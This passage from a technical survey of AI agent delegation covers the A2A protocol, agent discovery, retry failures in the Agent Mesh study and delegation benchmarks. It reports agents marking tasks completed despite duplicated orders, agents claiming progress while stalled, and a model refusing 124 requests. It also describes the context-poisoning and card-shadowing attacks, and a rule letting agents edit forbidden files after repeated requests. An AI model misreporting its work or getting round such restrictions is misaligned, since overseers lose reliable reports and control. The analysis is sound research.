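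If the server does not refuse, it tries to cancel the task and returns the task's updated state, but A2A Protocol warns that "success is not guaranteed". Unlike Hermes, A2A has no separate state for a cancellation that has not yet taken effect, so a task that is still stopping may show `WORKING`. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* tells clients to expect no more updates after a cancellation, if the agent supports it, but an end to the updates does not prove that the work has ended. The specification's description of `CancelTask` has no rule for reversing a booking or for stopping tasks that the remote agent has passed to others. If the travel agent cancels late, it should check with the hotel whether a reservation exists.

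The `AUTH_REQUIRED` state can give the client an earlier chance to prevent a mistake. Before it charges a card, the hotel's agent can pause and explain what approval it needs. The travel agent can approve, refuse, or put its own task into the same state and pass the question to its user. Refusing does not always stop the charge, because the hotel's agent may also get approval directly from a person and continue without waiting for the travel agent. Ghumare adds that entering the state does not by itself authorise anything, and that an agent must not assume an approval also covers later messages about the task.

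### Finding an Agent Card

In the exchange above, the client found the agent's card at a known address. This is the simplest of three ways to find a card, but it works only if the client already knows the provider's domain. A provider with several agents on one domain can publish a catalogue at a second fixed path that links to each agent's card.

With direct configuration, a developer puts the card or its address into the client's settings. This suits private agents and partners that already have a contract, but the client cannot find agents its developer did not know about.

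The third way is a curated registry, which a client can search by capability. A company might run one for its own staff, with rules about who can see which agents. FIPA's directory offered the same kind of search and had a standard interface. A2A defines no standard interface for registries, according to A2A Protocol's 2025 guide to discovery, and Ghumare found the same gap in September 2026. A client written for one registry may therefore not work with another.

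Searching by skill is also difficult because the protocol doesn't define a fixed vocabulary for skills. A skill has a name, a description, some tags and perhaps a few examples. One hotel might write "room booking" and another "accommodation" for the same skill, so in practice a model or a hand-written table has to match the task to the agent.

### Proposals for registries and directories

Several groups have tried to fill the gap. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares fifteen approaches. The table lists the six most relevant to finding another organisation's agent.

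| Proposal | How a client finds an agent | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A2A Registry | A person browses a website that regularly checks whether its listed agents are available | Programs cannot query it |
| AGNTCY Agent Directory Service | It searches connected servers using a shared list of over 100 skills | It does not directly index Agent Cards |
| Agent Network Protocol's discovery service | It searches an index of descriptions that the service collected from domains or that agents submitted | The protocol does not define how indexes share entries |
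| Agent Registration and Discovery Protocol | It looks up an identifier or a capability in directories that trust one another | It does not cover what happens after discovery |
| Agent Directory | It filters entries by name, capability, protocol or tag | The first version does not specify how directories connect |
| DNS-AID | It looks up records in the internet's domain name system | It covers one domain at a time, with no search by capability |

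Ericsson employees wrote the survey, and one of them, Jimenez, also wrote the Agent Directory proposal. The survey tested the approaches against five situations, from a fixed set of agents supplied with an application to an unrestricted search of the internet, and found that none covered all five. It also found no common format for describing agents, so a client that can read one directory's entries may need a translation to read another's.

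Entries can also go out of date. The Agent Directory and the Agent Registration and Discovery Protocol give each entry a limited lifetime, so the entry for an abandoned agent eventually disappears. An Agent Card at a fixed address has no such limit, and the provider cannot notify clients that have already read it. A client receives a change only when it fetches the card again.

AGNTCY (2026) argues that discovery does not need to settle on one format, and presents two further specifications, AI Catalog and Agentic Resource Discovery, as complementary. That may be realistic, but developers would still have to support several formats or rely on someone else to translate between them.

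The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has approved a charter for a new working group on a narrower problem. The charter, *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), covers how a client gets basic public information about an agent, such as its address, protocol and services. The scope includes finding all the agents of one known organisation, but excludes searching the wider internet, ranking agents, cataloguing capabilities and evaluating trust.

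At a session in July, before the approval, Eric Rescorla objected in the chat that the group would solve an easy problem and "have no plan to solve anything difficult", according to minutes from the IETF (2026). A narrow standard is easier to finish and could give competing directories a common starting point. But a travel agent looking for any hotel with a free room in Lisbon would still need a registry and a reason to trust its results.

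### What a signed card proves

An Agent Card is the provider's own statement about its agent and, like an entry in FIPA's directory, may be wrong. The hotel chain decides which skills to list, and the card has no standard fields for test results, error rates or an outside reviewer's findings.

A provider can sign its card so that clients can detect changes. It converts the card to a standard form, in which the same content always produces the same text, then signs that text with a private key. The client converts the card it received in the same way and checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone has changed the hotel's address since the card was signed, the check fails.

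The client also has to verify who owns the key. A signature can include a web address for the public key, so an impostor could sign a false hotel card with their own key and include its address, and the signature would be valid. To detect the fraud, the client needs independent evidence that the key belongs to the hotel chain, such as a store of keys it already trusts. The Linux Foundation promotes signed cards as a way to verify identity. Ghumare says more cautiously that a signature protects the card's integrity, and that the client must decide separately whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key. Signing is optional in version 1.0, and the specification only recommends that clients check signatures.

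| Check | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The server's security certificate | The client has reached a server for the hotel's domain | Whether the agent behind that domain deserves trust |
| A signature made with a key known to be the hotel's | The hotel signed this card, and nobody has changed it since | Whether its claims are true |
| The client's credentials | The hotel knows which client is calling | Whether the client's request is legitimate |

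Ghumare describes two attacks reported by the security company Palo Alto Networks. In shadowing, an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, so that clients send their tasks to the attacker. Checking the signature against a known key would catch this. In context poisoning, the card's descriptions or examples contain instructions for the client's model, which may read them while choosing an agent. A signature doesn't protect against this if the provider wrote the instructions, so a client should treat even a correctly signed card as untrusted text.

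None of these checks shows that an agent is competent or honest. A client could learn more by first testing the agent on small tasks with known answers. The results can go out of date, because the provider can replace the model behind the agent, and the card has no standard field for naming the model.

### The case for and against opacity

A2A is designed so that a client can use a remote agent without seeing its tools, memory or plans. A hotel chain can therefore offer a booking agent without exposing its pricing rules to a travel company that also sells competitors' rooms. Agents from different vendors can work together because neither side depends on how the other was built. The hotel can also move to a new model or framework without requiring clients to change anything.

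The client can benefit too. Google's *How A2A is Building a World of Collaborative Agents* gives the example of FoldRun, an agent that predicts protein structures. It chooses between three prediction models based on the molecule and adjusts the settings based on how confident the predictions are. Without it, a laboratory would have to manage very large databases and specialised hardware itself. The argument is reasonable, since much of the value of hiring a specialist is not having to direct every step, but Google created A2A and has an interest in its success.

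The same arrangement makes supervision difficult. If FoldRun chose an unsuitable model, the laboratory might see only `COMPLETED` and a plausible structure. The agent reports this state itself, and the protocol gives the client no way to check it against a record of the work. An A2A client gets only the states, messages and artifacts that the provider's server returns, whereas a Claude Code user can open a sub-agent's transcript and see which files it read.

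This has caused problems even inside one company. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, the cloud data company Eon describes moving three specialist agents of its internal assistant behind A2A. The protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about where an answer came from for a second person to check it. Eon would still choose A2A over writing a separate interface for each agent.

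Extensions can supply some of the missing information by letting an agent add data to its results. In one example from A2A Protocol, a citation extension attaches each source's title, web address and relevant passage to a summary of climate research. A client can open those sources and compare them with the summary, but it cannot tell whether the agent left out sources that disagreed. Task identifiers also help after a failure, because the two organisations can use them to match their logs if the provider chooses to share its own.

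This matters less when the client can check the result some other way. The travel company can confirm a reservation with the hotel's front desk, but a laboratory may have no quick test for a predicted protein structure, so it relies much more on what the provider chooses to disclose.

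## Agent Mesh: what goes wrong when a delegation is retried

A parent that receives no result from a child has to decide whether to retry the work. Agent frameworks usually handle this with methods from ordinary web services, such as retrying after an error and giving up after a time limit. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) describes what happened when a platform that delegates programming work relied on such methods. Some effects persisted after the attempt that caused them had ended, an alarm stopped agents that were making progress, and the platform's checks made some tasks impossible to finish.

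### The platform and its log of failures

The platform turns a project description into working software. It divides the project into components, and agents write, test and repair each one. Each agent has seven tools. Five read, list, search, write and edit files, one runs a named check, and one declares the task done. Agents have no command line, so their effects are easier to trace.

The team logged 147 incidents from 81 runs as it diagnosed them, and took the costs from saved records. For most incidents, it undid the fix and confirmed that the failure came back. It also recorded diagnoses that later proved wrong, such as a supposed duplicate-publishing bug in a component that was correct.

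The log is good evidence that the failures happened and fairly good evidence of their causes, but it can't show how common they are elsewhere. It covers one platform, the people who built the platform made the diagnoses, and they were more likely to write down interesting failures than routine ones. The platform was also changing for other reasons while they introduced fixes, so before-and-after comparisons do not measure how much a fix helped. Shaikh and colleagues propose a controlled trial with injected faults, and would abandon the work if the harm turned out to be small.

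### Why retries, timeouts and circuit breakers misfire

Retrying an operation is safe when it is idempotent, meaning that repeating it changes nothing further. Marking an invoice as paid is idempotent, but placing an order is not. Services can make an order safe to repeat with an idempotency key, a unique label that the client sends with the request and every retry. The service recognises a repeated key and returns its original response, as AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* explains. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* describes a payment library that retries automatically with such a key. If a repeat could do harm, a developer can turn retries off, as an AWS code example does for a step that charges a card.

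Both solutions suit a programmer who knows the steps in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it works. A harness can still attach a key whenever the agent calls a tool that accepts keys, though many tools do not. Shaikh and colleagues therefore overgeneralize when they argue that choosing steps this way leaves developers no place in the code to attach a key.

With a timeout, slowness counts as a sign of failure, which is why Hermes's old time limit kept stopping long reviews. Stopping a child does not undo what it has already done, and it wastes the tokens the child has used, whereas abandoning a web request wastes almost nothing.

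A circuit breaker is software that blocks calls to a service that keeps failing. In Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern*, it trips after a set number of failures within a set interval and later lets a few calls through to test whether the service has recovered. Because it counts failures, it never trips on an agent whose calls all succeed, even if the agent achieves nothing.

### One hundred orders

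Suppose a parent delegates 100 orders, one to each child. All 100 children place their orders, but 5 completion notices get lost. The parent can't tell a lost notice from an order that was never placed.

| What the parent does about the five | Total orders | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Retries blindly | 105 | 5 |
| Retries with the original keys | 100 | 0 |
| Checks first, and finds all five orders | 100 | 0 |
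| Checks first, but two orders are not visible yet | 102 | 2 |

These numbers are invented, because Shaikh and colleagues did not measure how often notices get lost. If retries also lost 5% of their notices, and the parent kept retrying until it had a notice for every order, the expected total would be 100 / (1 − 0.05), or about 105.3 orders. Never retrying would also give 100 orders here, but only because all five silent children succeeded. If two had failed, two orders would be missing.

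An idempotency key works only if the service honours it and the retry carries the same key as the first attempt. Delegation makes the second condition easy to break. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) computes the key from the agent's identifier, the type of action, its content and the time period. If a replacement child had a new identifier, retried in a later period or worded the content slightly differently, it would produce a new key, and the service would accept a second order. It would be safer for the harness to create one key per intended order before delegating, and give that key to every child that attempts the order.

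Checking first can fail because the original request may still be on its way. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking alone cannot solve this. Suppose a request times out, and consider two cases:

1. The request never takes effect. Any policy that completes the task must send it again, by some time T.
2. The request takes effect after a delay δ, and the service takes a further time λ to show new orders.

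If δ > T + λ, every check before the resend returns the same result in both cases. The policy therefore resends in the second case too, and the customer gets two orders. Waiting before the check helps only if δ has a known maximum. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes gave exactly one order in 99% of Li's simulated episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour did so in only 84%.

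Li tested nine models in 25,930 episodes. When an action's confirmation was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of episodes, because they checked before retrying. They duplicated the action in 56% of episodes when the request was still on its way. Automatic retries that the model could not see cut the share of episodes without a missing or duplicate action from 72% to 50%. Offering a key on every action that needed one reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. When the request was late, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate.

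In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. A parent that relies on a child's final report would therefore usually miss the second order. Li's services were simulated and each agent worked alone, so the rates may differ for sub-agents.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) applies a stricter rule. A retry is justified only if a valid key protects it, or if there is proof that the first attempt ended without effect and cannot take effect later. An empty search result does not meet either condition. Small changes in wording can affect whether a model follows the rule. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt described a second, invalid key as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt described it as a "Candidate recovery key". The larger Sol and Terra models chose correctly every time. The study used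 only four tasks, but its results are a reason to let the harness manage keys where it can.

### F1 and F2: loops without errors and false alarms

*Agent Mesh* finds that agents mostly fail by ceasing to make progress without producing an error (F1, the first of its seven findings). One agent made the same tool call 54 times in eleven minutes. Every call succeeded, and the loop ended only when a person stopped the run. Hermes's progress monitor would probably have missed this too, because it counts each new model call as progress.

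A harness can catch such a simple loop by comparing tool calls. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one that compares each call and its arguments with the last 20. It first issues a warning and, if the call recurs, asks the user whether to continue. Shaikh and colleagues now use a limit of four identical calls. An agent that varies its calls slightly would get past either check, so the harness also needs a limit on turns or spending. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) adds that such a limit must cover the loop.

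The second finding (F2) is that a progress check can give false alarms. After each round of repairs, the platform compared the identifiers in the agent's failure report with those from earlier rounds, and stopped the agent if they had not changed. For one class of failure, the only identifier was the name of the failed check, which stayed the same whether the agent had fixed four defects or none. In the third round, the platform therefore declared every such repair stalled.

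In one run, this reduced the number of working components from six to three. The first component to fail had initially crashed before its tests could run, then failed five tests, then two. Fixing each of those two required adding one missing entry to a data structure. The team changed the check to ignore identifiers that cannot change, and confirmed that the false alarm returned without this fix.

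### F3 and F4: leftover effects and misdirected repairs

The platform runs each agent in a temporary copy of the project, so a failed attempt normally leaves no changes behind. But changes made outside the copy remain (F3). One service kept its event log there, and 21 events built up over four hours and six runs of a check. A test that expected one event found three because it also counted events from earlier runs. No change to the component's code could have made the test pass. The published figures are slightly inconsistent, since six runs with three events each would make 18, not 21.

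The platform already prevents duplicates for one kind of action, its own recovery attempts. Before starting one, it must create a database record that can exist only once. This works because a developer listed those actions in advance. For effects that agents choose as they work, Shaikh and colleagues propose a ledger that would recognise repeats, but they have not built it, so their study does not show whether it would work.

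The platform can also give a repair to the wrong agent (F4). When a test failed, it reopened every component that declared the scenario being tested, even those that had not caused the failure. In one incident, a fault in two components led to repairs on five, and three of the agents making those repairs damaged working code. In another, the instructions named only files that the agents could not change. The agents spent 943 turns over 71 minutes on the problem, and 451 of those turns went to reading or searching.

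The platform now traces an event through the system and sends the repair to the component responsible for the first missing step. In one case, this reduced the number of affected components from five to two. If the evidence is ambiguous, the platform does not attribute the fault to any component.

### F5 and F6: delegations that cannot succeed

In twelve incidents, the platform's rules blocked correct work (F5). Shaikh and colleagues call such a delegation "unwinnable" because the agent complies with a rejection, receives the same rejection again, and uses up its budget. In one case, the platform misdiagnosed a fault and restricted the agent to the wrong files. The agent could not read the file that contained the defect, and spent 107 turns without getting a change accepted. In another, a check rejected a standard coding pattern described in the framework's documentation 16 times across four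 services.

Retrying such a task with a new child, or even a stronger model, only adds to the cost. The parent receives only a series of rejected attempts, so it may also conclude that the child is incapable.

A mistaken approval can be worse than a rejection. The platform lets an agent appeal against a diagnosis. One appeal correctly identified a defect, but the platform accepted it against the wrong file, which closed off every other route to a repair.

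Some faults appear only when the whole application runs (F6). The team added a check that starts the finished application and tests it as a browser would. After all the earlier checks had passed, this one found an unstyled website and links to pages that did not exist. But the new check soon also created an impossible task by using the wrong login method. A service correctly refused the login, and the platform spent about an hour on six rounds of repairs to that service, which had no fault.

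The platform now tests thirteen of its rules at start-up on work known to be correct, and does not start if any rule rejects that work. It also lets an agent edit a forbidden file after two refusals, because repeated requests suggest that the diagnosis behind the restriction was wrong. This is reasonable when the restriction came from a guess about where a bug is, but it would be dangerous if a user had set the restriction for security, because an agent could get around it by repeating its request.

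The twelve incidents overlap with the other findings because they include the false stall alarm, the misdirected repairs and the login problem. The platform is also unusually strict. A platform with fewer rules would block correct work less often but let more bad work through.

### F7 and the two kinds of adequacy

The last finding (F7) concerns unreliable tests. Agents on this platform write many of their own tests, and a test may pass once and fail the next time on identical code. A retry is then weak evidence of whether a repair worked. The platform records each result with fingerprints of the files, the software environment and the check. If two results differ even though all three fingerprints match, the platform sets the evidence aside instead of retrying.

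Shaikh and colleagues draw two general requirements from the findings. **Identity adequacy** means that a signal can distinguish two states that differ. **Evidence adequacy** means that a signal can change and is a sound basis for the decision. In the orders example, the harness must distinguish a retry from a new order and determine whether a missing notice is enough evidence to act on. The name of the failed check met neither requirement, because it did not distinguish progress from no progress and could not change.

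Shaikh and colleagues found identity problems in five parts of the platform, but one was the opposite of the others. The platform's commit identifier included a transaction number, so two attempts at the same work received different identifiers and the platform could not recognise the second as a repeat. Their solution is to identify work by its content alone, but that could suppress a legitimate order if a customer deliberately bought the same item twice. A useful identifier must therefore stay the same across retries and differ between separate requests, even identical ones.

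A signal can also change without being good evidence of progress. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes agents that report progress while nothing improves outside their transcript. Its remedy is an evaluator that checks the outside world, which in the orders example would mean asking the shop.

### Failures of the agents and failures around them

An earlier study, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), looked mainly at the agents themselves. It sorted failures in more than 1,600 records of agent runs into 14 types, in three groups: poor specification of the system or task (44.2% of failures), misalignment between agents (32.3%) and inadequate verification (23.5%). The systems ran on models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations, so these rates are now mainly of historical interest.

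The categories are still useful, but they can obscure the fact that a task was impossible. Someone who reads a record of an agent submitting the same rejected change ten times may blame the agent when the rule that rejected the change is at fault. Shaikh and colleagues could find such faults because they could change the rule and rerun the task.

Newer studies also find many problems in the software around the agents. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that orchestration and execution was the largest category of reported issues, at 22.0%. Workflow problems accounted for 57.0% of the causes in that category. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026) examines how ordinary restarts, replacements and shutdowns can break agents that are otherwise running correctly.

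Many failures also produce no error. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, faulty runs often finished without a clear error signal, and language models judging the failures disagreed about the causes. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studied failures that one production system's detectors missed and that people discovered hours to months later.

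## Experiments on whether models delegate well and whether it pays

In experiments published in 2026, most language models could create sub-agents and give them suitable work. The models were worse at limiting what each sub-agent could access and at judging when a single agent would be enough. On large programming tasks, sub-agents added a few percentage points to the score and roughly tripled the cost.

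### Giving each child the right work and access

*ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) is a test in which the parent cannot do the work alone. The parent reads only text and can open only some of the files, so it has to give images, video and audio to children that can process them. The children always run on the same small models, so differences in the results should come from the parent. The test has 41 scenarios, from fields such as law and medicine, with 258 rounds of questions. Some files change before 44 of those rounds, so an earlier answer may no longer be right.

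The parent manages its children with four tools. `CreateSubagent` sets a child's instructions, model, tools and the files it may open. `RunSubagent` starts the child on a task, in the foreground or the background, and can continue an earlier session. `ListSubagents` and `InspectSubagent` let the parent look up its children. A separate `Workflow` tool runs a short script that can start several children in parallel or in stages. The parent has no tool for cancelling a child.

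The overall score is the share of rounds the parent gets right, multiplied by the average of four measures of management:

- the share of the tool types granted to a child that the child used
- whether children meant only to read received no tools that make changes
- the number of files a child opened, divided by the number it was free to open
- whether children chosen for images, video or audio actually opened such files

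Claude Fable 5 came first. It got 74.4% of rounds right, and its score was

74.4% × (76.4% + 98.8% + 49.2% + 97.9%) / 4 ≈ 60.0%.

Claude Opus 4.8 contributed to this result by handling 124 requests that Fable 5 refused. Ten of the other eleven models scored between 43.9% and 53.8%, and the eleventh, the small GLM-4.7-Flash, scored 15.3%. Every model except GLM-4.7-Flash averaged between 76% and 81% on the four management measures, so the ranking depends mostly on how many rounds each model got right.

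Most models chose the right kind of sub-agent for images and sound. They did much worse at limiting access, and no model's sub-agents opened even half of the files they had permission to open. Xiong and colleagues treat this as a failure to minimize access, which is partly fair. But a sub-agent looking for one figure in a folder may need access to files that turn out to be irrelevant, so a perfect score would not be realistic. Sub-agents also tried to open forbidden files, on average 0.48 times each under GPT-5.5 and 5.78 times under DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attempt could mean that the parent had left out a file the sub-agent needed, or that the sub-agent had strayed from its task.

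Two errors were common in the answers. Some parent agents relied on an incorrect written transcript instead of having a child agent examine the original recording or image. In a smart-home scenario, this produced the wrong humidity reading. Other parents did not apply a change to later work. One acknowledged a correction in conversation but never added it to the document it was preparing. Each model got all the rounds right in almost none of the scenarios.

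In two thirds of the 5,564 calls that Xiong and colleagues counted, the models used sub-agents in the simplest way, starting a new session and waiting for the result. Only 13% of calls ran a child in the background outside a workflow, and 7% continued an earlier session. Claude Sonnet 4.6 continued a session in 5 of its 439 calls. The results are therefore good evidence about choosing and equipping children, but weak evidence about managing children that are already running.

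### Deciding when to delegate

In *MS-Eval*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the parent choose whether to delegate, whereas ClawArena-Team requires it to. They used 166 workplace tasks, such as surveying research papers and preparing a presentation about them. They marked 89 tasks as needing sub-agents and 77 as simple enough for one agent, and wrote a plan for who should do what. The parent could delegate different pieces of work with `Agent` and many similar pieces with `AgentSwarm`.

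The first two columns of figures show how often each model disagreed with those markings. The last two are ratios, calculated from the published scores, that compare runs with delegation to runs in which a single agent did the same tasks. The cost column covers only tasks that the model solved.

| Model | Did not delegate when it should have | Delegated when it should not have | Success relative to one agent | Cost relative to one agent |
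|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% | 0.74 | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 29.8% | 0.85 | 1.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% | 1.03 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 15.7% | 59.7% | 1.19 | 1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% | 1.29 | 0.96 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 79.7% | 9.0% | 0.75 | 1.7 |

GPT-5.6 Sol delegated almost everything, but it solved fewer tasks than it did alone and cost more per solved task. Of the eight models tested, only Kimi K3 had a higher success rate, worked faster and cost less with sub-agents than as a single agent. However, the tests used a modified version of Kimi Code, a harness from the company that makes Kimi K3, so models trained for other harnesses may have been at a disadvantage.

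GLM-5.3 nevertheless had the highest overall score, 24.6%, while Kimi K3 scored 17.9%. The overall score multiplies the benefit of delegating by how closely the model followed the prepared plan, and Kimi K3 followed it less closely. One experiment gives reason to doubt that the plans are the best way to do the tasks, and therefore that models should lose points for departing from them. Ding and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Flash the plans in advance, and it followed them closely. On the tasks it delegated, it succeeded about as often as a single agent and needed about 13% fewer steps, but cost 3.2 times as much. The plans favour parallel work, so a model that doesn't delegate when the plan calls for it may be sensibly saving money.

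The descriptions of the available sub-agents also changed how often DeepSeek V4 Flash delegated. With general types, such as an explorer and a coder, the model did not delegate on 52.8% of the tasks marked as needing delegation. With specialists, such as a financial analyst, that fell to 16.8%, but unnecessary delegation rose from 9.0% to 57.1%. Specialist descriptions can make a model delegate more, but in this test they did not make it much better at recognizing which tasks needed delegation.

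Ding and colleagues also compared every task with and without sub-agents available, for all eight models. Results were better with sub-agents in 625 cases and worse in 703. In 305 of the 625 better cases, the parent had not delegated, so the improvement must have come from its different instructions or from chance. Where delegation helped, it usually kept bulky material out of the parent's context or let work happen in parallel. Of the tasks that succeeded without sub-agents but failed with them available, more than half failed because a child's failure carried through to the final result. To prevent that, the parent would have had to check the child's work.

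### Stronger parents and better-equipped children

A weak model may not be able to manage sub-agents at all. In *The Harness Effect*, Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 22 business tasks and found that only the two strongest delegated reliably enough for practical use, scoring 0.85 and 0.86 out of 1 on delegation. The researchers all work at Writer, a company that sells agents to businesses, and they had an interest in the results because Writer made both the harness and one of the six models, Palmyra X6. The sample of 22 tasks is also small.

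The study by Ali and colleagues cannot show whether sub-agents save money. The new harness cut the average cost per task by 41% compared with the old one, which had no sub-agents. But it also reused stored computation more effectively and handled long conversations differently, and they did not test delegation separately.

In AOrchestra, a parent agent sets each child's instruction, context, tools and model. Ruan and colleagues tested whether this helps by comparing AOrchestra with four other agent systems, including the programming agents OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent. With Gemini 3 Flash, AOrchestra solved 80.0% of GAIA, a set of general research tasks, on the first attempt, and the best competing system solved 66.1%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, AOrchestra solved 52.9% and the best competing system solved 34.3%.

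AOrchestra's advantage depended heavily on the model. Averaged over three benchmarks, it led the best competitor by 22 points with Gemini 3 Flash but by less than 4 with DeepSeek V3.2. With DeepSeek, mini-SWE-agent solved 84% of the software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while AOrchestra solved 76%. The paper's headline figure is a relative improvement of 16.28% with Gemini, but the averages in its table, 71.6% and 49.5%, imply about 45%. The competing systems differed from AOrchestra in many ways besides delegation, so these results support the whole design more than any one part of it.

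Models also seem able to learn to delegate. Training the parent on examples of good delegation raised its GAIA score by 11.5 points. In a separate experiment, Ruan and colleagues had a model repeatedly revise the parent's instructions after looking at its results and costs. This raised the score by 3 points and cut the average cost by 18.5%.

### A few more points for about three times the cost

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, provide the most careful comparison of costs and benefits. They gave the same task, building a whole program, to a Codex agent working alone and to one allowed to delegate. In the NL2Repo benchmark, the agent works from a written specification of a Python library. In ProgramBench, it can also run a working copy of the program it must recreate. The scoring tests are hidden, so the agent has to decide for itself when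 it has finished.

Lyu and colleagues drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark. They saved the agents' work every five minutes and scored each saved version, which let them compare the two arrangements after equal time and equal spending as well as at the end. This table gives the final results, with the average cost of a run:

| Model and benchmark | One agent | With sub-agents | Gain in points | Cost multiple |
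|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, NL2Repo | 67.7% for $3.02 | 70.6% for $11.56 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ProgramBench | 76.2% for $5.69 | 77.4% for $18.32 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol, ProgramBench | 69.5% for $1.77 | 71.0% for $5.52 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, ProgramBench | 79.5% for $5.50 | 84.2% for $14.30 | 4.7 | 2.6 |

All costs are calculated at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, so for the newer models they reflect how many tokens the agents used rather than what a customer would pay.

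The gains are small compared with the normal variation between runs. When GPT-5.6 Sol did the same ProgramBench task twice in the same way, its two scores differed by about 7 points on average. In the last row of the table, a single task accounts for 2.5 points of the 4.7-point gain, and the median gain was 1.5. Still, scores were slightly higher with sub-agents in all four comparisons.

After five minutes on NL2Repo, the agent with sub-agents scored 47.2%, while the single agent scored 16.9%. NL2Repo's tests check each module separately, so work done in parallel counts immediately. ProgramBench tests the complete program, and nothing passes until an agent has written the file that connects the modules. Sub-agents gave GPT-5.6 Sol no early lead on that benchmark.

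When each had spent $3 on NL2Repo, the single agent scored 67.1% and the agent with sub-agents scored 31.5%. On ProgramBench, they scored 67.6% and zero. The single agent stayed ahead on ProgramBench until spending reached about $23, well after it had usually finished. Sub-agents are therefore a poor choice for someone with a fixed budget, though they may suit someone willing to pay a lot for a slightly better program.

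When the children ran on a cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the average score was below the single agent's on both benchmarks and the cost was still higher. On NL2Repo, the Luna children accounted for 3% of the total cost. The parent alone cost 1.6 times as much as a single agent, so most of the extra cost came from the parent.

A smaller test with Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code gave similar results. On ten ProgramBench tasks, sub-agents raised the average score from 90.7% to 95.5% at 3.1 times the cost, with nearly all the gain on hard tasks. They did not help on ten NL2Repo tasks. Opus 5.5 was also more selective on ProgramBench, starting at most two sub-agents on six of the ten tasks, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol delegated on every task in the main experiment, much as it did in MS-Eval.

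### Much of the gain on hard tasks comes from checking

The benefit was larger on hard ProgramBench tasks. It was large on Atlas, a tool for managing database structures, but a single agent could match it with one added sentence of instructions. In this third arrangement, Lyu and colleagues told the agent to run the original program through all its commands and options before writing any code, and to check the results again at the end.

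| GPT-5.6 Sol on atlas | Average score | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 47.4% | $2.20 |
| One agent, told to check against the original | 75.0% | $3.80 |
| With sub-agents | 76.8% | $31.00 |

Sub-agents added 29.4 points for an extra $28.80, or about $0.98 a point. The additional sentence added 27.6 points for $1.60, or about $0.06 a point. Someone who already used the sentence would pay another $27.20 for 1.8 more points, or about $15 a point. A difference that small could easily be chance.

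The sentence worked because the single agent had been stopping too soon. Lyu and colleagues read 17 of the single-agent runs on hard tasks, and in every one the agent stopped just after one of its own checks passed. Many of those checks were too narrow. For example, when recreating skeema, another database tool, the agent never tested its program with a reachable database.

The sub-agents mostly did the missing checks. Across ten runs on atlas and four other hard tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol created 151 sub-agents, which ran the original program and reported how it behaved. The parent wrote all the code in the finished programs. On the four of those tasks for which Lyu and colleagues break down the cost, the sub-agents accounted for 67% to 89% of it in each run.

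The sentence helped unusually much on Atlas. Over sixteen hard tasks, sub-agents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score by 8.8 points and the sentence raised it by 6.7, but on the median task sub-agents added 4.9 points and the sentence added 1.3. Most of the sentence's benefit came from five tasks. It did little for GPT-6 Sol and slightly lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's average. When the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, the sentence did not help.

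Most real projects have no finished copy of the program to check against. On four hard NL2Repo tasks, Lyu and colleagues instead told the single agent to check every example in the specification, and its score fell on all four. Better feedback did help on another NL2Repo task, the sqlparse library. Without access to the tests, long runs averaged 71.5% for a single agent and 82.0% with sub-agents. When given a fifth of the tests, both setups scored 86% to 87% on the rest. These were only a handful of runs on one library, but they suggest that a developer who can supply good tests should do that before adding sub-agents.

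### What remains in very long runs

Lyu and colleagues also ran an experiment in which early stopping could not explain differences between agents, because they told the agents to continue every time they tried to finish. Agents working alone ran for up to 20 hours, and those with sub-agents usually for up to four. The experiment used three hard tasks: delta, which displays differences between files; lightningcss, which compresses web-page styles; and solar, a compiler. They chose delta partly because sub-agents had helped so much there, so its results probably overstate the usual benefit.

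At equal cost, GPT-5.6 Sol with sub-agents did much better than the single agent on delta (84.0% to 75.2% after $260), about the same on lightningcss, and worse on solar.

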